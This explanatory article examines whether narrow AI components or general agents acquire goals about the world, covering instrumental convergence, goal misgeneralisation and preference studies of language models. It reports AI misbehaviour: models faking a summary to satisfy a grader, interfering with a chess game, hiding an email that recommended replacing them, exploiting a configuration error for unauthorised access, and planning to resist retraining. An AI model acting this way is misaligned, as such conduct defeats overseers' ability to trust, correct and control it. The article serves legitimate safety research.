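# Narrow AI components and general agents: keeping a component's goals within its task

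## Narrow components, general agents and goals about the world

A narrow AI component is a trained model that does one bounded job inside a larger system, such as translating a sentence, ranking search results or picking a chess move. A general agent is a system that can plan and act toward a wide range of goals, including goals that its training never covered. Engineers can often get the same work done by combining several components or by giving the whole assignment to one general agent that works out the steps. AI safety researchers care about the choice because the two designs may differ in the goals the finished system pursues, as well as in what it can do.

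Domain-bound goals lie entirely inside a limited domain. For example, the rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and the rules of logic determine whether a formal proof is valid. Goals about the world depend on the state of the real world outside the task, such as whether a company's revenue rises or a particular machine keeps running. A system with a goal about the world can have reasons to interfere with people, money or computers that a purely domain-bound system lacks.

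A goal in this sense is what a system's behaviour steers toward. An objective is the measure that training improves, such as the share of games won. Developers choose the objective, but the resulting goal may differ from it.

### Components, sub-agents and services

A sub-agent is a component that chooses its own steps toward a task set by another part of the system. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation between AI agents, describes an arrangement that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex now support, in which a main agent splits an assignment into sub-tasks and launches a sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent is responsible only for its own sub-task. It works in a separate context window (the text a language model can take in at once), with a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and returns its results to the main agent. *Multi-agent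 Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which concerns agents that write machine-checkable proofs, describes much the same boundary. Its sub-agents cannot see the conversation of the agent that launched them, and act only on the instructions, notes, files and model they receive.

Systems also differ in how they acquire their abilities. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two approaches. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for the tasks it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and then handles new tasks with little or no training specific to them. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which has many uses but required people to design a separate device for each one. His example of the generalisation-based approach is large language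 models. He expects generalisation to matter most for work such as running a company, where nobody can supply the millions of practice runs that task-specific training would need. Every trained system generalises to some extent, so the difference between the two approaches is one of degree.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler starts from task-based systems. He defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, contrasts a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler thinks combinations of services could supply what people want from a general agent. His definition is useful even to someone who doubts that, because it sets three separate limits and a system can meet one while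 breaking another. For example, a translation system that returns a single sentence has a bounded result, but it would not be a service in Drexler's sense if it could rent a thousand computers for a month to polish that sentence.

### What a chess engine represents

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by playing against itself. For chess, its neural network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the grids encode the pieces, how often the position has occurred, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal, and counters for the fifty-move rule and total moves. A single position takes 21 grids, or 1,344 numbers. A version that receives eight positions, the current one and the seven before it, uses 119 grids and plays slightly better. The network's output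 is also a set of grids, which represent possible moves.

The developers also gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it used the rules during its search to simulate the positions that follow from a sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. Apart from the rules and a couple of technical settings, such as a cap on the length of games, it had no knowledge of the domain.

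A world model is a learned internal representation that predicts how an environment changes and responds to actions. AlphaZero has something close to one for chess, although its designers supplied the rules that predict the next position and the network learned how to judge positions. These predictions cover only the board. Nothing in the program's input represents the power supply, the opponent's patience or the computer on which it runs. If one move would annoy the opponent into pulling the plug and another would not, the search cannot register the difference, so it cannot favour a move because it keeps the machine on.

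The word "general" in the 2017 title describes the learning algorithm, which works for several games. Drexler points out more broadly that learning capacity and competence are separable in AI development. Engineers routinely use a learning algorithm to produce a system that does not contain that algorithm, so a general training method can produce a very narrow system.

### Four dimensions of scope

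A component's scope is the set of limits on its knowledge, objective, time horizon and affordances. Its knowledge is what it has learned and the information it receives. Its objective is what training improves. Its time horizon is how far into the future training improves outcomes; a component is myopic if training improves only the outcome of the present step or episode. Its affordances are the actions, tools and communication channels available to it. AlphaZero is narrow in all four respects. Its knowledge is limited to chess, its training improves the results of games, its horizon ends with the game, and its only action is to choose a legal move.

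Most systems are less uniform. Drexler's main example is machine translation. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these and a translator that misunderstands the subject will pick the wrong word. Yet its task is only to turn one string of text into another, and the task ends when the sentence is translated. Drexler cites Google's neural translation system, which the company trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers found that a multilingual version represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning as well as vocabulary. Its task was still only to translate the sentence it was given. The evidence comes from systems of 2016 and 2017, which were far weaker than today's, and Drexler leaves open how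 many other tasks require such broad knowledge for such a limited goal.

Drexler's contrasting example is a system trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) to maximise the net flow of money into certain accounts, with freedom to read and write anywhere on the internet. The objective can be stated in one line, but its scope is very wide because the system has an enormous range of possible actions and no bound on its time horizon. Drexler points out that it could raise the value of a bet against a company by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

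In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents differently, by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their scheme suits a regulator who must compare finished products. It is less convenient for a designer who wants to keep a component within its task, because "generality" can combine what a system knows with what it can do, and the translation example depends on distinguishing the two.

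### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument that a harmless task can produce a harmful system also uses chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the abstract posted before publication, Omohundro (2007) defines such "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

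In a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so any course of action that ends with it off has very low value, judged by its goal. A system that selects high-value actions will therefore select ones that keep it running. It will also favour actions that get it more space, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while very smart people continued to dispute it.

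The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general version its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that the same means tend to serve many different goals. These means include self-preservation, protecting the goal itself from change, and acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. His case for self-preservation applies only to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, because such an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists later.

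The main dispute is over how much that condition excludes. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess is narrow, but that turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. This narrow goal seems unsafe because "the best possible game" sets no limit on quality, resources or time. With Drexler's three bounds in place, converting the planet would not help, because the result is due in a few minutes and the budget is fixed. He concludes that instrumental convergence holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that for bounded tasks the familiar subgoals would waste effort, so training for efficiency can suppress them. He adds that intelligence does not change this. Bostrom himself argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal,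 and a final goal can be a bounded task. The argument about what would serve a bounded goal is sound, but it does not establish whether training will produce a system with such a goal.

*The Fantasies Around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, gives a blunter reply. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space in which its designers defined them. On this view, a program cannot step outside the game to win, however much computing power it has, because its goal does not apply there. The post grants that a program whose search space includes actions beyond chess might well find the tactics Omohundro describes. It gives the example of an armed military drone that is taught chess, and says its teacher should not be surprised when it shoots its opponent.

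With that concession, the two sides are mostly talking about different machines. The Utrecht argument is right about AlphaZero. Omohundro's definition includes "actions in the world", so it assumes a robot that can represent its own off switch, can do something about it, and values games it has not yet played. The phrase "its goal is to play good chess" fits both machines, so it is not enough to determine which one has been built. For AlphaZero, a reader can find out by checking the list of input grids. The designers of a large language model never write such a list, because the model's picture of the world comes from training on an enormous body of text.

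### Narrow tasks and general systems

A general language model asked to win at chess has the same task as AlphaZero but very little else in common with it. It has learned from text about computers, opponents and cheating as well as about openings, and if it has tools, it can do more than move pieces. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested general language models in this situation. Some reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) interfered with the game instead of playing it out. The experiment used a single toy setting and models that are now several generations old, so it is evidence that the behaviour can occur but a poor guide to how common it is now.

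*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model must complete a list of small tasks, including summarising an article, but the article file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Summarising an article is a very narrow task, but the model could still represent the grader, whereas a chess engine cannot represent the person keeping score.

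Every frontier model tested showed such behaviour at least sometimes in most of the eight settings, with Grok 4 highest and the two Claude models lowest. The authors also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate by 32% to 170%. The training data for all four pairs included mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The relative increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Practice on tightly specified problems therefore seems to have had some effect in quite different settings, although some of the models had also trained on a broader set of tasks.

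These findings do not show that the models have goals about the world. A model can make up a summary to improve its score within the task without any interest in what happens afterward. One of the eight settings comes closer to Omohundro's robot. In it, an email assistant must mark messages as worth reading or not, and one message recommends that the user replace the assistant. The study measured whether models hid that message more often than a similar one about a different product. It treats a difference as a sign of concern for ratings, though an observer could not easily tell that concern from self-protection. This setting was not among the three with the highest average rates.

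Sub-agents have the same problem, because "sub-agent" describes a role that any kind of model can fill. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents sharing a job, and ran every arrangement on two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Ding and colleagues gave their sub-agents titles such as Financial-Market-Analyst, restricted the research specialists to reading, and stopped every sub-agent after 100 steps or two hours. These measures limit what a sub-agent can do and how long it runs, but they remove nothing the underlying model learned, so a narrow task does not make the system narrow. The two-hour cut-off also does not change how far ahead the outcomes rewarded in the model's training were.

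When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit a particular feature of the setting, or gave them a way to give up on an impossible task, the models gamed the task much less often but did not stop entirely.

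## How training on real-world data can give a system goals about the world

The argument that training on real-world data can lead to goals about the real world rests on the idea that a system can in principle pursue anything it can represent. A language model can make up a summary to satisfy a grader, for example, only because it has some representation of the grader. Text written by people describes money, computers, employers and AI systems, so a model trained on it can represent all of these. Researchers disagree about whether training actually makes them the object of a model's goals.

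### Representing people, resources and the system itself

A system can promote an outcome without representing it. Drexler notes that software can best avoid being discarded by providing valuable services without disrupting its own operation. The programs in use at any time therefore tend to behave in ways that preserve them, though none of them needs to represent its own survival. He calls such a tendency a tropism, the word for a plant's growth toward light. But a tropism suits only the circumstances that produced it. To protect itself from an unfamiliar threat by a new method, a system would have to predict what the threat would do, which requires a representation.

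*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "situational awareness" for a system's skill at recognising which general knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge to choose actions. A system with high situational awareness would know that it runs on physical hardware, how its supervisors respond to different behaviour, and how people might deploy other copies of it. The term does not imply consciousness, and researchers can test for the skill by observing behaviour.

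The researchers ran simple tests on GPT-4, a model that the AI company OpenAI released in March 2023. It correctly answered 85% of two-choice questions about itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). When asked how an earthquake in San Francisco could affect it, the model replied that a quake might damage the data centres it relied on and cause outages. The researchers also showed it the opening paragraphs of ten news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It classified all ten correctly, citing the date on which its training data ended. When the articles contained no dates, it used clues such as a person having a different job at the time, and it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may have told the model its cut-off date in instructions that users could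 not see.

Unlike AlphaZero, GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, could connect an earthquake to its own outages. Its answer doesn't suggest a preference about the outages, but a system would need this kind of knowledge before it could have such a preference. Ngo and colleagues expect training to strengthen situational awareness because this awareness helps with ordinary work. For example, a model answers questions better if it can tell what it doesn't know.

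### Why varied goals require a world model

A system that pursues an outcome through many steps must also know how its actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it can reliably meet a varied enough set of multi-step goals. The result rules out, for such agents, an approach the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model.

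Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, there is a fixed probability *P* that the next state will be *s′*. The agent sees the current state in full, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can combine in sequence or as alternatives. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

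The theorem assumes that the agent is competent but not necessarily perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. This is called a regret bound, and regret is how far the agent falls short of the best. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

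Under that assumption, and for any *n* greater than 1, the agent's choices alone are enough to calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error no larger than this:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

If an event has an even chance of happening and *δ* is 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is almost useless, but it falls to 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a *δ* of 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but at depth 1,001 its choices would still reveal the probability to within about 0.07. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks as *δ*/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*. An agent can still lack knowledge of rare events, because the error may be large compared with a very small probability.

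In the proof, an algorithm gives the agent many either-or goals like the robot's and calculates the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. If the robot goes looking for an engineer, for example, that is evidence that the repair was less likely to succeed. Since the method works for every agent that meets the assumption, each agent's policy (the rule that maps a situation and a goal to an action) must contain this information, however developers trained the agent.

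Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, defined here as agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. A myopic agent therefore does not need a world model, though it may have one. This definition is stricter than having goals limited to the current episode, which can contain hundreds of steps. An agent that can meet varied goals within an episode may well need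 a world model.

The first theorem supports only limited conclusions. The environment can be very small, as the 20-state test shows, and an agent that can meet every goal in a maze needs only a model of the maze. The agent also has no goal of its own, because it receives each goal from outside. The theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it. It covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes real companies and cities.

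The theorem does support the weaker claim that an accurate model of an environment is enough, in principle, to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective in that environment. The proof requires a system to be competent at only a small set of simple goals. A system that can manage a warehouse for its owner therefore already has much of the knowledge it would need to manage it for some other purpose.

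### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the two differ. This is distinct from the specification gaming described earlier, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers specify the goal perfectly, and that both problems can occur in the same system.

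The first experimental demonstrations used small video games and predate today's language-model agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a large variety of these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The training reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so an agent that went right earned as much, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

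The agents still picked up many coins by accident, because the coin was often in their way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is small, and may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and better still with more. The results were less encouraging in a related maze experiment, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a larger region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

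They give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new situations, and there must be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. They consider both conditions weak, because most real problems require varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They expect a system to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

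Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues, each about evaluating an expression with exactly two unknown variables, whose values the model had to request. When they asked for the value of 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. All ten examples fitted both the intended rule and the rule "ask at least one question first". Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that the model could do the intended task in the new situation, but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. The model need not represent a goal internally.

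None of these systems acquired a goal about the world. The CoinRun agent could have learned to pursue the coin, the right-hand side of the level or the wall behind the coin, because these were on the screen, but it could not have learned to pursue something outside the game, such as electricity. A much wider range of goals fits the training data of a language model that works with real people and computers. If a model scores well whenever a human supervisor approves of its work, doing the work, pleasing the supervisor and raising the recorded score all fit the data equally well. CoinRun shows that a correct reward does not determine which of several such goals a system will learn, but it does not show how likely a system is to learn a goal about the world.

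### Broadly scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues imagine a large model that developers first train to predict text and other data, then train with reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, with rewards based on human ratings. They argue that such a system, if capable enough, will probably learn broadly scoped goals, which apply to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations.

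Part of the argument is about how models generalise. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. This suggests that it had learned a representation of following instructions that did not depend on the language. More capable systems might similarly generalise to longer and more ambitious tasks than those they were trained on. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a goal without restrictions can be simpler to represent than one with them. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

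A system may also learn goals from what different tasks have in common. Ngo and colleagues assume that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many of them could repeatedly reinforce acquiring resources. The correlation need not be perfect, because a system could learn the goal together with a few exceptions. Instrumental convergence picks out resources for much the same reason, because what helps with many training tasks will usually help with many later ones. But here the system pursues resources for their own sake, as a habit rewarded in training, rather than as a means to other goals.

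Langosco and colleagues produced a small example of this in a game called Keys and Chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and the delay reduced the value of its reward.

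Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that broader training would remove many accidental correlations, as placing the coin randomly did. If some levels have the coin on the left, going right no longer reliably reaches it. But more variety does not remove a correlation that holds because the proxy is useful. Money, information and computer access help with most tasks, so adding more tasks of the usual kind gives training more chances to reinforce seeking them. Developers would have to add tasks in which extra resources are useless or counterproductive, as extra keys were in the test version of the game. Whether enough such tasks would prevent the problem in large models is still an empirical question, because the experiments used only small games.

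Ngo and colleagues note a more abstract reason to expect broad goals, from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that maximises expected success may make ever larger plans to remove the last bit of doubt, even when it is almost certain it has achieved its goal. This argument assumes that the agent has no limit on effort. Drexler's bounds on time and resources are meant to supply that limit, so the argument applies only if training has failed to instil them.

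Ngo and colleagues describe their analysis as conjecture about future systems. They consider it an open question how much existing networks plan toward internally represented goals, and they base their argument on the expectation that such planning will become more common. In a 2025 update, they cite measurements of language models' preferences as one sign of this.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler wrote his report before that paper, but his translation example directly challenges the idea that broad knowledge leads to broad goals. His translator only turns one text into another, and giving it more knowledge or intelligence would improve its output without changing the kind of task it does.

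Drexler also argues that safety does not require clear boundaries between areas of knowledge. Google built a translation system with 137 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and different groups of these, known as experts, came to specialise in different features of language. Drexler expects later systems to have modules for chemistry, history and mathematics whose training overlaps, because a module for the history of chemistry would benefit from all three. No one had to write a formal definition of translation to keep Google's system on its task, because the training data, the measure of success and the limits on resources defined the task implicitly.

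Drexler also considers a harder case, in which researchers have trained agents to explore simulated worlds with something like curiosity and imagination. Human-like general competence may require this kind of learning. He argues that human-like skills would still not bring human-like goals. On his account, life goals do not emerge simply from applying curiosity and imitation to bounded tasks, however many there are. People expect such skills and goals to go together because of assumptions drawn from biology, where minds evolved under competition and each animal learns from its own experience.

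This reply is convincing against the claim that knowledge or skill must produce goals about the world, but weaker against the claim that training might produce them. Langosco and colleagues also draw on evolution, but for the narrower point that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. That point does not depend on competition between animals, and it applied to the Keys and Chests agent, which had no rivals and no life history.

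Drexler concedes that learning about and acting in the human world brings particular risks. Flexible action can be disruptive in physical settings from industrial parks to battlefields, and in the world of information it can support political manipulation or absorb people's attention. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and making conversations as long as possible. He considers such skills more problematic than expertise in theorem proving or engineering design.

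XiaoIce also exposes a gap in the translation argument. A translator is kept narrow by its objective, not by its type of input and output, since a chatbot also takes in text and produces text. Developers can score a translation by comparing it with the original and a reference version, regardless of what the reader does next. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations rewards replies that influence the user, because the length of a conversation depends on what the user does next.

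### What else must be present

Flexible pursuit of goals about the world therefore requires knowledge of the world, but that knowledge is not enough. PlaNet, a 2018 agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, uses three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment, another predicts how actions will change it, and a third estimates the reward in the predicted states. The agent generates many possible sequences of actions and refines its plan toward those with the highest predicted total reward. Without the reward model, PlaNet would have the same knowledge of its environment but no basis for preferring one future to another. A single neural network may combine these functions in ways that are much harder to separate.

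Goals and predictions can also go wrong independently. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions normally make an agent more reliable, but if its reward model is biased, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

A goal about the world requires some way of ranking outcomes in the world, and behaviour that depends on the ranking. Reinforcement learning is likely to produce both when the reward depends on what the system's actions cause over several steps. Ngo and colleagues allow that a model trained only to predict text might also acquire goals, by learning to imitate people who have them. A system with such a goal can affect the world only if it has some means of acting, even if that is just sending messages that someone reads.

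### From translation to long tasks

The translation example does not carry over directly to a system trained by reinforcement on long tasks. An agent trained to repair software over several hours of work, for example, is scored on the state of the computer at the end, after hundreds of actions. Obtaining a password might raise this agent's score in training, though it would not help a translator. The agent also has to keep running long enough to finish. Drexler is right that subgoals reaching beyond the task would waste effort, but subgoals within the task could still be useful and take little effort.

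Ngo and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's tests of its model o1 as an example of seeking power. The model found a configuration error in its programming environment that gave it access to a part of the system it was not supposed to reach. It used the access to obtain hidden information and complete its task in an unintended way. This behavior is equally consistent with a goal limited to completing the task, since gaining access was the quickest way to finish and there is no sign in the case that the model sought access for any other purpose.

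*What goals will AIs have?*, an essay accompanying a scenario about AI systems trained around 2027, considers what such a system would pursue after extensive reinforcement on short, medium and long tasks. Its candidates include the goals in the developers' written specification, the goals the developers actually intended, a distorted version of either, high scores, and proxies such as knowledge or power. The main argument for high scores is that a system with any other goal would sometimes score lower than it could, and training would then adjust it. But training has finitely many steps, and situations where high scores conflict with another goal may be too rare to matter. The essay also notes that most people are not obsessed with whatever reinforces their behaviour. It presents the candidates as competing hypotheses.

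In this scenario, only a tiny share of the training tasks last a week, and the system can do week-long work mainly because it generalises from shorter tasks. If that is realistic, developers could not count on short training tasks to keep a system's abilities short-range. As its abilities extend, its goals might stay within the task, as Drexler would expect, or extend too, as Ngo and colleagues fear. Ngo and colleagues cite one experiment from 2024 that favours the second possibility. In it, Claude models explicitly planned beyond the current episode to prevent later training from changing a goal they had already learned.

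## Experiments on the preferences of models trained on human text

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models trained on human text have preferences about the state of the world. Their experiments measure three different things that are easy to confuse. A model can state a preference when asked which of two outcomes is better. It can act on a preference when offered a choice, for example by doing the task it picked. Or it can pursue an outcome unprompted while it is supposed to be working on something else, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it resists being switched off. Unprompted pursuit is the hardest of the three to measure.

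### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. A model that always picks the first option therefore counts as indifferent.

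They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how highly the model ranks it. Because the answers vary, their method treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[ (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal means, the model chooses each half the time, because Φ(0) is 0.5. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it chooses the one with the higher mean about 84% of the time, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The researchers call a model's preferences coherent if a single set of means and variances accurately predicts its choices.

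Another test of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fit of the utility function also improved steadily with capability, which the researchers measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

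Some of the results concern instrumental convergence. In 20 small scenarios, larger models tended to rate a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to, as an agent would if it valued means for their ends. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion, and this did not change with scale. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

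The most widely discussed result comes from an experiment in which the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare various numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve for each country and calculated how many lives in one country the model valued the same as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

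All of these are stated preferences. Some questions allowed a free answer, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these questions were still hypothetical. Coherence alone doesn't show what such answers mean, because a language model can produce a consistent ranking on almost any basis. In a control test in a later study, models put names in alphabetical order almost perfectly, which doesn't imply that they want things to be in alphabetical order.

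### Sensitivity to the form of the question

The finding about nationality depends on whether the model can give a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries, using two rating scales. A four-point scale forced it to favour one side, and its choices again produced a similar hierarchy of countries. A five-point scale added the option "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

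This is strong evidence against treating the exchange rates as deeply held values. They are not pure noise, though, since the forced choices produced a hierarchy in both studies. GPT-4o may have slight leanings that affect its answer only when it can't abstain, which the fitted curves then turn into large ratios. Or its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, whatever else it learned. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny favouring one population if asked outright. The two studies also calculated their scores differently, and the test of neutrality covered only one model and one topic.

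Khan and colleagues found similar instability across five models and 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models rated job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values, asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in games where a player divides a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits, but hiding the social context made them more likely to maximise the payoff.

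The original method nevertheless works on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated it with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, reports that the models again valued people unequally, rating people from sub-Saharan Africa above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims above Christians. Models therefore answer a fixed kind of question consistently, but may give different answers to a slightly different kind.

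### Acting on a preference when offered a choice

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose. Research on language models sometimes blurs this distinction. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares a model's general principles with its decisions in detailed scenarios, and calls the decisions revealed preferences. In one scenario, the model controls a runaway trolley and must decide whether to divert it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such a choice is still hypothetical, because the model had no reason to think it was real.

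In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose a task and then start doing it. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers reward, since companies want models that will do tedious work.

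The researchers also found that when models chose between questions to answer, cycles became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67. But some weaker models strongly tended to pick the first option, or the second, because of its position. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest tendencies, the trend for questions weakened somewhat, and the trend for a separate set of occupational tasks was no longer statistically significant. These preferences are also mostly about the model's own work, such as a dislike of alphabetising, rather than goals about the world.

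In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested preferences about the world outside the model. They had five leading models rank 72 entities that a person might donate money to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the earlier rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The question acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which the researchers say may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. Even so, the result shows that a model's stated preferences can carry over into its advice to users.

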